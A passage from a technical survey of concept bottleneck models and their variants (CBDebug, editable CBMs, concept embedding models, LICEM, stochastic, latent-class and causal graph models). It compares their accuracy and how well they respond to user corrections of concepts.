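| Original model | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Deletion only | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Deletion and ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| Reweighting without altered images | 74.2% | 56.1% | 55.6% | 87.3% |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

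Deletion helped PIP-Net a little and hurt the post-hoc CBM badly. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that the number of concepts is the reason. PIP-Net learns between 100 and 200, while the post-hoc CBM relies on 10 to 30, so fewer remain after deletion. The harm on MetaShift doesn't necessarily contradict the gains that Yuksekgonul and colleagues found there, because the edits differed. Their volunteers deleted a concept for one class, whereas CBDebug's users deleted it for all classes, including any for which it was useful.

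The original post-hoc CBM had "forest" and "tree" among its top five concepts for landbirds. After these were deleted and the model was retrained in the ordinary way, another background concept, "bamboo", entered the top five. After CBDebug, all five concepts described the bird, among them "iridescent bill" and "hawk-like body".

Enouen and Galhotra also let a language model choose the concepts to remove, which let them add two datasets. On the CelebA faces, worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. Deletion alone lowered the average to 19.9% because it left the model without the information it needed to make predictions. On ISIC, a set of skin images, the score rose from 39.3 to 58.0 on a scale where 50 is chance, so the repaired model still performed poorly.

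The results vary a lot between runs. The 51.9% for the post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds has a standard deviation of 16 points, and reweighting alone did slightly better there, so it isn't clear that altering the images is always worthwhile. The comparison with deletion is more convincing, since CBDebug did better in all four columns. The user marks a concept as unwanted for the whole task, so the method can't keep "water" for one class and drop it for another.

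### Approximating a retrained model

Retraining takes time, and a hospital that corrects its records every week may not want to start again each time. Hu, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models*, estimate what retraining would produce without doing it. They use influence functions, a statistical tool for calculating how a fitted model depends on each training example. Once training has finished, the pulls of all the examples on the weights $\theta$ cancel out. Taking away example $m$ leaves a small imbalance, and a single step corrects for it:

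$$\theta_{\text{new}} \approx \theta + H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z_m; \theta).$$

Here $\nabla \ell(z_m; \theta)$ is the gradient of the example's loss, and $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the total loss curves around the current weights. To correct a wrong concept label instead, the method subtracts the gradient under the old label from the gradient under the new one and makes the corresponding update to the weights.

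In a CBM this has to happen twice, first to update the encoder, which changes the concept scores, and then to adapt the task predictor to the new scores. Deleting a whole concept also leaves the new encoder with fewer outputs than the old one, so their weights don't line up. Hu and colleagues solve this by keeping the deleted concept's place and fixing its value at zero. A linear task predictor ignores an input of zero, so the predictions are the same as if the concept were gone. The full Hessian of a neural network is too large and unstable to invert, so Hu and colleagues use a standard approximation to it.

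The approximation took less than 1% of the time needed for full retraining. After concept labels were corrected in 3% of the knee examples, full retraining took 298 minutes and the approximation took 2.4. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 0.8825 and 0.8808 respectively. For the birds, the time fell from 86 minutes to 39 seconds with a similarly small loss. (Hu and colleagues also give a figure of 22–30%, which doesn't fit these measurements.) They also tested whether deleted training examples leave a trace, using an attack designed to identify which images a model was trained on. Deletion closed about four-fifths of the gap between the attack's average scores for training images and for images the model had never seen.

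The same calculation ranks concepts by how much the model depends on them. On the bird data, removing the ten most influential concepts lowered the F1 score by more than 0.025, and removing the ten least influential changed it by less than 0.005. Someone editing the model can therefore quickly estimate how much a deletion will affect its performance.

In *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) extend the method to adding new training examples and test the effect of repeated edits. Each edit is an approximation, so errors could accumulate until the model no longer resembles a retrained one. They corrupted 10% of the bird data and corrected it in ten rounds, each time editing the model from the previous round. With corrupted species labels, accuracy rose from about 77.3% to 79.6% and ended within 0.2 points of full retraining. With corrupted concepts, the edited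 model stayed behind the retrained one by a steady margin.

These methods suit cases where the corrected dataset is right and only the computing time is a problem, such as when an X-ray was mislabelled or a patient withdraws consent. They may not remove shortcuts, because they approximate ordinary retraining, which can replace one shortcut with another. On Waterbirds, Enouen and Galhotra saw ordinary retraining replace "forest" and "tree" with "bamboo", and an edit that matched retraining perfectly would have made the same substitution.

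## The concept embedding model

An incomplete concept set limits a CBM's accuracy, and editing the model's weights can't raise that limit. The concept embedding model (CEM) removes the limit by giving each concept a vector instead of a single number. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues designed it for tasks with too few concept labels to describe the task label fully (*Concept Embedding Models*, 2022).

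### Two vectors per concept

A deep network first turns the photograph into an internal representation. For each concept, two small layers convert this representation into two vectors of equal length, one for "present" and one for "absent". A scoring function reads both vectors and outputs the probability $p_j$ that concept $j$ is present. The CEM then mixes the vectors in that proportion:

$$z_j = p_j \, z_j^{\text{present}} + (1 - p_j) \, z_j^{\text{absent}}.$$

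The task predictor receives the mixed vectors of all the concepts, joined end to end. It was a single linear layer in the 2022 experiments, but it can be a deeper network. All parts of the model train together, as in a joint CBM.

Suppose the only concept is "black wings", each vector has three numbers, and the task predictor uses the first number as the score for "crow", the second for "raven" and the third for "gull". For a photograph of a crow in strong glare, the network produces (4, 1, 0) for "present" and (0, 1, 3) for "absent", but gives "black wings" a probability of only 0.1. The mixed vector is

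$$0.1 \times (4, 1, 0) + 0.9 \times (0, 1, 3) = (0.4, 1.0, 2.7),$$

so the model predicts "gull". A user who sees that the wings are black sets the probability to 1. The mixed vector becomes (4, 1, 0), and the prediction changes to "crow".

For a photograph of a raven whose "present" vector is (1, 4, 0), the same correction gives the prediction "raven". A CBM with one hard concept could not give different predictions for the two photographs, because its task predictor would receive the number 1 in both cases. In a CEM, the correction selects a vector that the network has computed from the photograph, and this vector can contain much more than the fact that the wings are black.

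### Why it is universal and hard to read

A small construction shows that a CEM can represent any classifier, even with a single concept. Let the "present" and "absent" vectors be identical. For every crow they are both $(1, 0, 0, t)$, for every raven $(0, 1, 0, t)$ and for every gull $(0, 0, 1, t)$, where $t$ is the logit for "black wings". The scoring function reads only the fourth number, so the concept score can be as accurate as in any other model. The task predictor reads only the first three, so the species is right whenever the vectors are. An ordinary deep network computes those vectors from the photograph, and such a network can represent any mapping from photographs to species. (The vectors needn't grow with the number of species. Two numbers can replace the first three, because a linear layer can tell apart any number of points on a circle.)

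This construction also shows why a CEM is hard to interpret. Mixing two identical vectors gives the same result whatever the probability is, so the concept score has no effect on the predicted species. A user who saw "black wings: 0.97" next to "crow" might reasonably take the first as a reason for the second. Trained CEMs are less extreme, since they do respond to corrections, but a user still can't tell from the concept scores whether the prediction depends on them heavily, slightly or not at all. Debot and Marra therefore class the vectors as a side channel, and their measurements suggest that models trained only for accuracy use it even when the concepts suffice.

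Supervising the vectors with concept labels ensures that each concept can be read from its vectors, but it doesn't keep other information out. In Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' own plots, the mixed vectors for "white wings" form two clear clusters, for birds with and without white wings, and within each cluster birds of the same species lie close together. The vector for a wing colour therefore also holds information about the species. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues nevertheless argue that all the input information flows through the concepts, because the concept labels supervise the whole of each vector, and that the predicted label therefore depends completely on the concepts.

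Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also propose a concept alignment score, which measures whether images grouped by their vectors for a concept share the same label for it. On CUB, the CEM scored 86.1 out of 100 and a soft CBM 80.8. However, a standard network trained without concept labels scored 82.1, above the CBM. The researchers suggest this is because many bird attributes occur only in certain species, so a network that separates the species also separates the attributes. The score is therefore weak evidence that a vector represents its concept and nothing else.

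A linear task predictor does not make the CEM's predictions interpretable either. With 112 concepts and 16 numbers per vector, it has 1,792 weights for crows alone, and each weight applies to a number that has no name. On the published scorecard, the CEM gets a "yes" for universality and a "no" for interpretable predictions, and both marks seem right.

### Random corrections during training

To help corrections work, CEM training uses a procedure called RandInt, which randomly replaces each predicted probability with the true concept label, usually with a chance of one in four. On CUB, this corrects an average of 28 of the 112 concepts in each training photograph. Without RandInt, the task predictor learns from mixtures, such as 60% "present" and 40% "absent", and may rarely receive a pure vector until a user makes a correction. RandInt also trains it on pure vectors, and for these the label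 loss adjusts only the vector that matches the true concept label.

On CUB and CelebA, CEMs trained with RandInt gained significantly more from corrections than CEMs trained without it. On CelebA, the CEMs trained with RandInt also outperformed ordinary CBMs once a large share of the concepts had been corrected. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report these gains as curves, not as a single figure. The benefit levelled off at a correction probability of about 0.25, and higher probabilities slightly reduced accuracy before any corrections. RandInt added little training time.

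The procedure was less useful for other architectures. It slightly helped CBMs on CUB but hurt them on CelebA, where the concepts are incomplete. In a CBM, a correction replaces a soft score, which may carry extra information about the label, with a bare 0 or 1. A CEM keeps that information in the vector it switches to. RandInt therefore trains the model to use corrected vectors well, but does not reward it for removing unrelated information from them. Even the construction with two identical vectors would incur no penalty during RandInt training.

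In *Learning to Receive Help*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023) identified two further weaknesses in RandInt. It penalises a wrong label equally however many concepts have been corrected, and it is designed for users who choose concepts at random. Their successor model, IntCEM, learns which concept users should be asked about next and penalises errors more heavily after a series of corrections. An error after $T$ corrections counts $\gamma^T$ times as much as one before any corrections, or about 1.8 times as much for six corrections at their usual $\gamma = 1.1$.

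IntCEM gained more from random corrections than the CEM and the CBMs on all five tasks tested. On CUB and CelebA, correcting about a quarter of the concepts raised its accuracy by roughly 10%. After many corrections, an IntCEM corrected on randomly chosen concepts even outperformed a CEM for which an oracle used the true label to choose the most helpful concept each time. Before corrections, however, IntCEM's accuracy on CUB was about one percentage point lower. IntCEM also showed more leakage than the CEM, so training a model to respond well to corrections did not make its concepts purer.

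### The 2022 experiments and newer results

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared the CEM with a standard network, hard and soft CBMs, and a hybrid CBM, which adds neurons without assigned meanings alongside the concepts. They used three small synthetic tasks as well as CUB and CelebA. All the models had a linear task predictor, and the hybrid's bottleneck was the same size as the CEM's.

| Task accuracy | Standard network | Hard CBM | Soft CBM | Hybrid CBM | CEM |
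|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 99.3% | 51.3% | 51.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Trigonometry | 98.5% | 77.8% | 98.4% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Dot | 97.6% | 48.0% | 48.2% | 96.7% | 97.1% |
| CUB | 73.4% | 67.1% | 73.0% | 70.7% | 77.1% |
| CelebA | 26.8% | 24.2% | 25.1% | 30.2% | 30.6% |

The synthetic tasks isolate different weaknesses of the CBM. In XOR, the linear layer limits accuracy, and training did not find the soft scores that would overcome this limit. In Trigonometry, the concepts are the signs of three hidden numbers, and the label is whether the first two add up to more than zero. The signs of those two numbers determine the label when they agree, which is half the time. Otherwise the model can only guess, so the highest accuracy hard concepts allow in theory is 75%. (The hard CBM scored 77.8%, but on a test set of only 600 examples.) The soft CBM exceeds 75%, presumably because its scores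 also reflect how far each number is from zero. In Dot, the label is whether two hidden arrows point in roughly the same direction, and each concept compares one arrow with a fixed reference. Among the concept-based models, only the two with a side channel did better than guessing.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used CelebA to test an incomplete set of concepts on real images. They took eight facial attributes, used all 256 combinations as the labels, and gave the models only six of the attributes as concepts. Knowing all six still leaves four possible labels. The CEM beat the standard network on this task, which suggests that the concept labels helped it learn better features from the roughly 16,900 images.

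On CUB, removing three-quarters of the concepts barely reduced the CEM's accuracy, as expected of a universal classifier. It still reached 76.8% with 28 concepts. The hybrid did equally well with 28 concepts, at 77.2%, and its lower score in the table has a wide confidence interval (64.3% to 77.7%), so the CEM's accuracy advantage over it is doubtful. The advantage over CBMs is clearer. In the 2023 experiments, which removed three-quarters of the concept groups, the CEM fell from 79.0% to 75.5%, while a joint CBM that used logits fell from 78.2% to 68.4%.

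The CEM and the hybrid differed much more in how they responded to corrections. Correcting concepts barely changed the hybrid's accuracy, and after several corrections even the ordinary CBMs overtook it. On CUB, the hybrid had 1,680 unnamed neurons next to its 112 concepts, so its task predictor could work with little use of the concepts. A smaller side channel might have given them more influence. The CEM benefited from corrections on both datasets. It also tolerated a few wrong corrections, while the CBMs quickly lost accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues present this tolerance as a reason to trust the CEM, but they suggest that it arises because the wrong vector still contains information about the label. That information also makes the CEM's concept scores less informative.

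The claim that corrections help a CEM more than a CBM holds mainly for incomplete concept sets. On CUB, where the concepts are complete, the joint and independent soft CBMs tended to gain more from correct interventions than the CEM. Newer results in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) point the same way. Park corrected the concepts one at a time, starting with the most uncertain, and averaged the task accuracy over the whole process. On CUB, the CEM averaged 87.5%, compared with 96.0% for a hard CBM. The CEM also scored lower on CIFAR-10 (79.1% versus 81.9%) and CIFAR-100 (44.3% versus 45.2%).

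The CEM no longer has a clear lead in accuracy before corrections either. Park's own bottleneck, which has no side channel but models how concepts occur together, reached 72.4% on CUB, compared with 69.6% for the CEM. Both used a smaller image network than the CEM had in 2022. So a side channel may be unnecessary when the concepts describe the task well.

### Correcting other concepts and editing the model

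Like a CBM, a CEM computes each concept's probability separately, so it fails the criterion of expressive interventions. Park kept the CEM's vectors and task predictor but replaced the separate probabilities with a mixture of typical concept combinations. Correcting one concept then makes some combinations more likely, which updates the other concepts. This raised the average accuracy during corrections on CUB from 87.5% to 99.3%.

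The problem with editing the model is harder to fix. A linear CBM has one weight from "dog" to "table", but a CEM with 16-number vectors has 16, and none of them has a meaning on its own. Setting all 16 to zero removes the effect of the "dog" vector on "table", but the network computes every other vector from the same representation of the image, so the vector for "grass" may also indicate a dog. A person can therefore change the weights but cannot predict from the concept names what the change will do, so the scorecard's "no" for model interventions is fair.

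### Other ways to add information

The CEM belongs to a family of models that supplement the concepts with a side channel. Mahinpei and colleagues described an early model of this kind in 2021. The models differ in what the side channel carries and how the task predictor uses it.

| Design | What it adds to the concept scores | How it predicts the label | Is the predictor readable? |
|---|---|---|---|
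| Hybrid CBM | Neurons without assigned meanings | Linear layer in the 2022 tests | The formula is, but the extra neurons have no names |
| Concept residual model | An embedding of the input | Neural network | No |
| CBM with additional unsupervised concepts | Unlabelled concepts, and weights computed for each input | Weighted sum | The formula is, but the unlabelled concepts have no names |
| Hybrid post-hoc CBM | A correction to the label's score | Readable predictor plus the correction | The concept part is, but not the origin of the correction |
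| Concept embedding model | Two vectors per concept | Linear layer or neural network on the mixed vectors | No |

The hybrid post-hoc CBM separates the two sources of information most clearly. If the concepts contribute 2.1 to the score for "crow" and the side channel adds 1.4, a user can see both amounts, though only the first has an explanation. In the concept residual model, a neural network combines the embedding with the concepts, so a user cannot see how much each contributes.

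The CBM with additional unsupervised concepts, which Sawada and Nakamura proposed in 2022, has a subtler problem. It predicts with a weighted sum, but a network recomputes the weights for each photograph. "Black wings" might count strongly towards "crow" in one photograph and hardly at all in the next, and the sum doesn't show why. Deep Concept Reasoner, a related design, generates a logic rule for each input instead of weights. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) extends the family by adding a side channel to the stochastic CBM.

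### A readable version for text

The linearly interpretable concept embedding model (LICEM) keeps the CEM's vectors but tries to make the final step readable. De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised Interpretable Concept-based Models for Text Classification*, introduced it for tasks such as rating restaurant reviews, and a journal version followed in 2025. LICEM applies its weights to the concept scores and uses the vectors only to choose the weights:

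$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_j w_{ij}(x) \, \hat{c}_j + b_i(x).$$

Here $w_{ij}(x)$ is the weight of concept $j$ for label $i$, between −1 and 1, and $b_i(x)$ is a general bias. One network computes each weight from the concept's vector, and another computes the bias from all the vectors. In one example, a reviewer praises the food but feels rushed by the service. LICEM correctly predicts a positive rating and gives "good food" a weight of +1. When the reviewer also complains about noise, the true rating is still positive, and LICEM gives the same prediction and explanation.

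LICEM was about as accurate as the CEM on one dataset and somewhat less accurate on the other two.

| Task accuracy | CBM with linear layer | CEM | LICEM | Standard network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB restaurant reviews | 71.4% | 89.6% | 89.3% | 88.8% |
| MultiEmotions-IT | 42.7% | 77.0% | 73.3% | 75.7% |
| Drug reviews | 34.6% | 66.8% | 63.3% | 63.7% |

LICEM's lead over the CBM is large on all three datasets, but its exact size is uncertain because the CBM's results had standard deviations of 7 to 10 points. In another version, a large language model supplied the concept predictions, so LICEM needed no human concept labels. This version's accuracy was 88.8%, 83.5% and 66.5% on the same datasets, which was half a point lower than the supervised LICEM on CEBaB and at least as good on the other two.

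LICEM restores functional interpretability, since a person can check the sum for any one review, but not representation interpretability, because the weights and the bias depend on vectors that nobody can read. The bias is the most obvious weak point because it can contain any information about the review. This freedom makes LICEM a universal classifier, just as the vectors do for the CEM, but if all the weights are close to zero, the formula reduces to "positive, because the bias is 0.9". De Santis and colleagues did not test whether the formulas help users. LICEM is also no easier to edit than the CEM, because a user who disagrees with the weight for "good food" in one review has no fixed weight to change for other reviews.

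## Stochastic and graph models, where one correction changes other concepts

In a CBM or a CEM, a user who corrects "black wings" also has to correct "black back" by hand. Stochastic models learn how the concepts vary together, so correcting one can change the others. Graph models learn directed links between concepts, and a correction carries over to every concept further along the links.

Havasi and colleagues made an early attempt in 2022 with the autoregressive CBM, which predicts concepts one after another, each from the photograph and the concepts before it. Correcting the tenth concept directly affects the later ones, but updating the first nine requires extra sampling. Predicting in sequence is also slow. In *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024) found that this model took 15 times as long as an ordinary CBM to process CUB's test photographs.

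### Correlated concept scores

Vandenhirtz and colleagues proposed the stochastic CBM as a faster alternative. It treats the concept logits as draws from a joint normal distribution. For each photograph, a network outputs the mean of every logit and a covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of logits varies together. To make a prediction, the model draws a set of logits, converts each one to a probability and draws a 0 or 1 for each concept. A linear layer predicts the species from these hard concepts, and the model averages its predictions over many draws. If the logits for "black wings" and "black back" are strongly correlated, a draw tends to contain both attributes or neither. The model can therefore represent that a blurred bird is either a crow or a white gull, which a standard CBM cannot.

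Suppose "black wings" has a mean logit of −1 and "black back" a mean of −0.5. Each has a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Write $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ for the two logits, and subtract from the second the part that follows the first:

$$e = (\eta_2 + 0.5) - 0.8(\eta_1 + 1).$$

The covariance of $e$ with $\eta_1$ is $0.8 - 0.8 \times 1 = 0$. In a joint normal distribution, zero covariance means independence, so fixing $\eta_1$ leaves $e$ alone, with mean 0 and variance $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$. If a user confirms that the wings are black and the model sets $\eta_1$ to 2, then

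$$\eta_2 = -0.5 + 0.8 \times (2 + 1) + e = 1.9 + e.$$

The mean logit of "black back" rises from −0.5 to 1.9, which corresponds to a rise in probability from about 0.38 to 0.87. (Averaging over the spread of the logits as well, as the model does, gives 0.40 and 0.86.)

The same argument works for several corrections at once. Let $S$ be the corrected concepts, $R$ the remaining ones, $\mu$ the means, $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix and $\eta'_S$ the values that the model sets for the corrected logits. The remaining logits are again normally distributed, with

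$$\bar{\mu} = \mu_R + \Sigma_{RS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(\eta'_S - \mu_S), \qquad \bar{\Sigma} = \Sigma_{RR} - \Sigma_{RS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\Sigma_{SR}.$$

The covariance matrix can be different for each photograph or the same for the whole dataset. A single matrix is easier to inspect, but the per-photograph version was more accurate on both image datasets. The per-photograph version requires the network to output 6,328 numbers per photograph for the 112 concepts of CUB, and nearly 400,000 for the 892 concepts that Vandenhirtz and colleagues used with CIFAR-100. To discourage spurious links, training penalises the off-diagonal entries of the inverse covariance matrix. An off-diagonal entry of zero means that two logits have no direct connection once all the others are known.

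### Choosing the value of a corrected logit

The user supplies a 1 or a 0, but the update requires a logit. Koh and colleagues set corrected logits to the 95th or 5th percentile of their training values, which could move the logit in the wrong direction here. If "black wings" already has a mean logit of 3 and the 95th percentile is 2, confirming the black wings would lower the logit and make "black back" less likely. Vandenhirtz and colleagues therefore require the logit to move in the direction of the user's answer, but not so far that it overwhelms the original predictions. Their method picks the value within a 99% confidence region around the mean that makes the user's answers most probable. It uses this value only to update the other concepts, and gives the task predictor the corrected concept as a 1 or 0.

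For a single correction, the region covers every logit within 2.58 standard deviations of the mean, and the chosen value always lies at its edge. In the example, the method sets "black wings" to 1.58 and raises "black back" to about 0.83. If the model had already been right, with a mean of 4 for "black wings", confirming that concept would still move its logit to 6.58 and raise "black back" by as much as before, although the user had added almost no information.

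Park objects that this procedure conditions on a chosen logit instead of on the concept being present. The two can give very different results. A logit only sets the odds of a concept, so the concept's presence is weak evidence that its logit was high. In the example, exact conditioning (by numerical integration) raises the probability of "black back" from 0.40 to only about 0.49. The procedure therefore greatly overstates how strongly the two concepts are linked under the model's own distribution.

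It still worked well in the 2024 experiments. Before any corrections, the per-photograph version reached 69.9% on CUB, against 67.7% for a hard CBM, and 71.7% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, against 69.7%. Its concept probabilities also matched the true frequencies more closely, which matters because users in these experiments first corrected the concepts with probabilities nearest 0.5. Concept accuracy and task accuracy both rose faster than in the CBM, the CEM and the autoregressive model, especially over the first few corrections. The autoregressive model caught up only when users had corrected most of the concepts. The comparison with the CEM is less informative, because Vandenhirtz and colleagues trained it without RandInt, the random corrections during training that normally prepare it for users' corrections.

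### Adding correlations to a finished model

An existing CBM doesn't need to be retrained to get these benefits. Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, froze a trained CBM and added a small module that predicts only the covariance. They also tried training this module on randomly corrected concepts. The table gives their results on CUB with one covariance matrix for the whole dataset. The second column gives task accuracy averaged over the whole process of correcting concepts.

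| Model | Accuracy before corrections | Average accuracy during corrections | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | 67.4% | 95.5% | 2.0 hours |
| Stochastic CBM | 65.5% | 96.7% | 2.3 hours |
| Post-hoc version | 68.4% | 96.8% | 12 minutes |
| Post-hoc version, trained with corrections | 68.2% | 97.0% | 3.9 hours |

The 12 minutes are in addition to the two hours for the CBM, so the method saves time only if the CBM already exists. The simple post-hoc version also did worse than the stochastic CBM over the first few corrections, the ones a busy user is most likely to make. Hoffmann and colleagues tested only one dataset, and their stochastic CBM was almost three points less accurate than the same version in the 2024 experiments, so small differences between the rows mean little. Switching the module off restores the original CBM's predictions exactly, which is a more distinctive advantage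 than saving time. A hospital could therefore keep a model that a regulator has approved and use the correlations only where it has permission.

### When the concepts are incomplete

Correlations don't make a model a universal classifier. The stochastic CBM's prediction is an average over concept profiles,

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(y \mid c)\, p(c \mid x),$$

so the photograph affects only how much weight each profile gets. The covariance matrix helps the model find the right profile but adds no information to it. Leakage aside, the model therefore faces the same accuracy ceiling as a hard CBM when species such as crows and ravens share a profile.

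*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, from October 2026, measures the drawback and proposes a remedy. It adds 20 unnamed yes-or-no variables to the concepts and models all their logits with one joint normal distribution. Correcting "black wings" then updates the unnamed variables along with the other concepts, whereas in a hybrid CBM the side channel does not change. Training also simulates a user who corrects every concept. The model updates the unnamed variables to match, and an extra loss penalises it if the label is still wrong.

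The experiments used CUB and AwA2, a dataset of 50 animal species, with both full and reduced concept sets.

| Task accuracy | CUB, 112 concepts | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 85 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| Hard CBM | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |
| Stochastic CBM | 71.3% | 49.0% | 91.9% | 68.4% |
| CEM | 70.5% | 64.8% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
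| Residual stochastic CBM | 71.8% | 68.2% | 92.8% | 91.8% |

With nine concepts on AwA2, the stochastic CBM does no better than the hard CBM. Perfect concept predictions wouldn't have saved it, because a linear layer that received the true values of the nine concepts reached only 76.2%. The residual version recovers almost all of the loss. (The standard network uses no concepts, so its drop on CUB must have some other cause, and gaps of a few points between the two CUB columns may too.)

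The residual model also responds to corrections. On CUB with 22 concepts, its accuracy passed 90% once all of them were correct, while a linear layer given only the true concepts reached 84.9%. The extra loss matters more as the side channel grows. With 500 unnamed variables and no extra loss, correcting concepts barely changed the accuracy. With the loss, the model responded about as well as it had with 20 variables. This suggests that corrections can still work with a large side channel if training rewards the model for using them.

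Correcting a concept changes an unnamed variable only if the network has learned a covariance between the two. For example, the network might give both "black wings" and an unnamed variable high means in most photographs of black birds. If the two have no covariance within a single photograph, correcting "black wings" doesn't change the unnamed variable.

### Typical profiles in place of correlations

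Park's latent class CBM, from November 2026, replaces the normal distribution with a mixture of $K$ typical concept profiles, such as "black all over". Each profile belongs to a latent class, and within a latent class the concepts are independent. If $\pi_k(x)$ is the weight of class $k$ for a photograph and $p_{kj}(x)$ is the probability of concept $j$ within that class, then

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(x) \prod_j p_{kj}(x)^{c_j}\,(1 - p_{kj}(x))^{1 - c_j}.$$

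When a user reveals that concept $j$ is present, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each class by $p_{kj}(x)$ and rescales the weights to sum to 1. The probabilities within each class stay the same.

Take the blurred photograph again, with equal weight on a "black all over" class and a "white all over" class. Suppose that black wings and a black back each have a probability of 0.95 in the first class and 0.05 in the second. Before any correction, "black back" has a probability of 0.5. Once the user confirms the black wings, the weight of the black class rises to 0.95, and the probability of a black back becomes

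$$0.95 \times 0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.905.$$

This conditioning is exact and doesn't require choosing a logit or running an optimisation. The mixture is also more flexible than the normal distribution because, with enough classes, it can represent any pattern of dependence between yes-or-no concepts, while a covariance matrix describes only how pairs of logits vary together.

| Model | CUB after five corrections | CUB, average | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-100, average |
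|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | 76.8% | 96.0% | 81.9% | 45.2% |
| Stochastic CBM | 87.5% | 98.0% | 83.0% | 48.5% |
| Latent class CBM | 96.9% | 99.3% | 84.5% | 51.0% |

The averages are again task accuracies over the whole correction process. On the two CIFAR datasets, the stochastic CBM's accuracy dropped after the first few corrections, while the latent class model's rose steadily. Park attributes the drop to the forced shift in the corrected logit, which is largest when the concept is very uncertain and can then push other concepts in the wrong direction. Exact conditioning may not explain the whole advantage, because Park also trained the latent class model's task predictor on true concept labels, which prepares it for corrected inputs.

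The lead on CUB after five corrections is also partly due to how Koh and colleagues cleaned the labels. They gave every photograph of a species the same concept profile, so at most 200 of the $2^{112}$ possible profiles ever occur, and a mixture of typical profiles describes such data ideally. In Park's likelihood results, the latent class model typically gave the complete correct profile a probability of about 30%, compared with roughly 1 in 10,000 for the stochastic CBM. The concept labels in the CIFAR datasets vary from image to image, so the gains there are better evidence that the method will work elsewhere.

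Park's latent classes are fairly easy to interpret, even though the model learns them without species labels. One class on CUB contained blackbirds, a grackle, a cowbird and an American crow, which come from different families but are all uniformly black.

### Learning a graph of concepts

A correlation between two concepts has no direction. *Causal Concept Graph Models* (Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) introduced a model that learns directed links from some concepts to others. The model treats the label as another variable in the graph, so the designer doesn't have to decide in advance which concepts feed into it directly.

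Suppose the model has learned the graph "black wings → black back → crow". As in a CEM, the encoder first computes a "present" and an "absent" vector for each of the three variables. "Black wings" has no incoming arrow, so the model predicts it from its own two vectors and then mixes them. A neural network predicts "black back" from this mixture and the two vectors for "black back". Another network predicts "crow" from "black back" in the same way.

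During training the graph is still changing and may contain loops, so the model can't simply follow the arrows. It makes a provisional prediction of every variable from the photograph, and then a final prediction of each variable from the provisional values of the others. Training replaces these provisional values with the true labels, which reduces leakage and prepares the networks for corrected inputs. A matrix $A$ holds the strength of each possible arrow. Its starting values depend on how much the label of one concept reveals about the label of another, and the model drops any arrow whose strength falls below a threshold. With $k$ variables and a constant $\beta$, the penalty

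$$\operatorname{Tr}\Big(\big(I + \tfrac{\beta}{k} A \cdot A\big)^k\Big) - k$$

removes the loops. Multiplied out, it adds up the strengths of paths that lead from a variable back to itself, so it is zero only when no such path exists.

Dominici and colleagues measured accuracy averaged over all the variables, both concepts and label. On CelebA, the graph model reached 78.2%, compared with 79.0% for a CBM and 79.6% for an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, it reached 93.3%, compared with 92.2% for the CBM and 94.9% for the ordinary network. Its main benefit came from corrections. Dominici and colleagues report that correcting seven groups of attributes on CelebA improved accuracy on the uncorrected variables by about 15 percentage points. The CBM and the CEM reached a similar gain only after users had corrected every concept. Users can also see from the graph which corrections are pointless, since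 a concept with no path to the label can't affect it.

The arrows show which concepts a prediction uses, but not how it uses them. A neural network computes each variable from vectors with no assigned meanings, so an arrow from "black back" to "crow" doesn't show whether a black back makes a crow more or less likely, or whether this depends on the beak. A user can test this by changing "black back" and watching the output, but the result applies only to that photograph. Dominici and colleagues also calculate how strongly each concept affects another on average, which ranks the arrows but doesn't explain them. The published scorecard's "no" for interpretable predictions is therefore reasonable, although a graph is more informative than the CEM's unnamed vectors alone.

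### Blocking a path

A user can also set a variable to a chosen value and cut its incoming arrows, so that its usual causes no longer affect it. In causal inference, this is called a do-intervention. Users can do this to answer "what if" questions about the model or to block an unwanted influence. For example, if "attractive" affects "hire" only through "qualified", fixing "qualified" stops "attractive" from affecting "hire".

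Dominici and colleagues compared the effect of one variable on another before and after such a block. On CelebA, none of the effect remained in the graph model, 98% remained in the CBM, and the effect in the CEM rose to 106% of its original size. The graph model's zero follows from its design, because the user has cut the path between the two variables. Attractiveness may still influence the model's output, because the network for "hire" also receives vectors that the encoder computes from the photograph, and these may contain the same information without passing through "attractive". Changing the "attractive" variable cannot detect this, so a successful block is weak evidence that the model is fair.

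### Causal transparency and causal reliability

A model is causally transparent if users can see which of its variables determine which others. It is causally reliable if that structure also matches real-world causes. Dominici and colleagues claim only transparency. In their example, a model might predict smoking from lung cancer and then heart attacks from smoking. A user could follow every step and correctly predict how the model will respond to a change, even though lung cancer doesn't cause people to smoke.

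Their CelebA results show that the arrows can't all be read as real-world causes. One published graph has an arrow from "attractive" to "wearing lipstick". In a separate table of "what if" examples, changing a face to "wearing lipstick" also changes it to "attractive", which requires an arrow in the other direction. The two results presumably come from different trained models. Each may describe its own model correctly, but they can't both be right about what causes people to wear lipstick.

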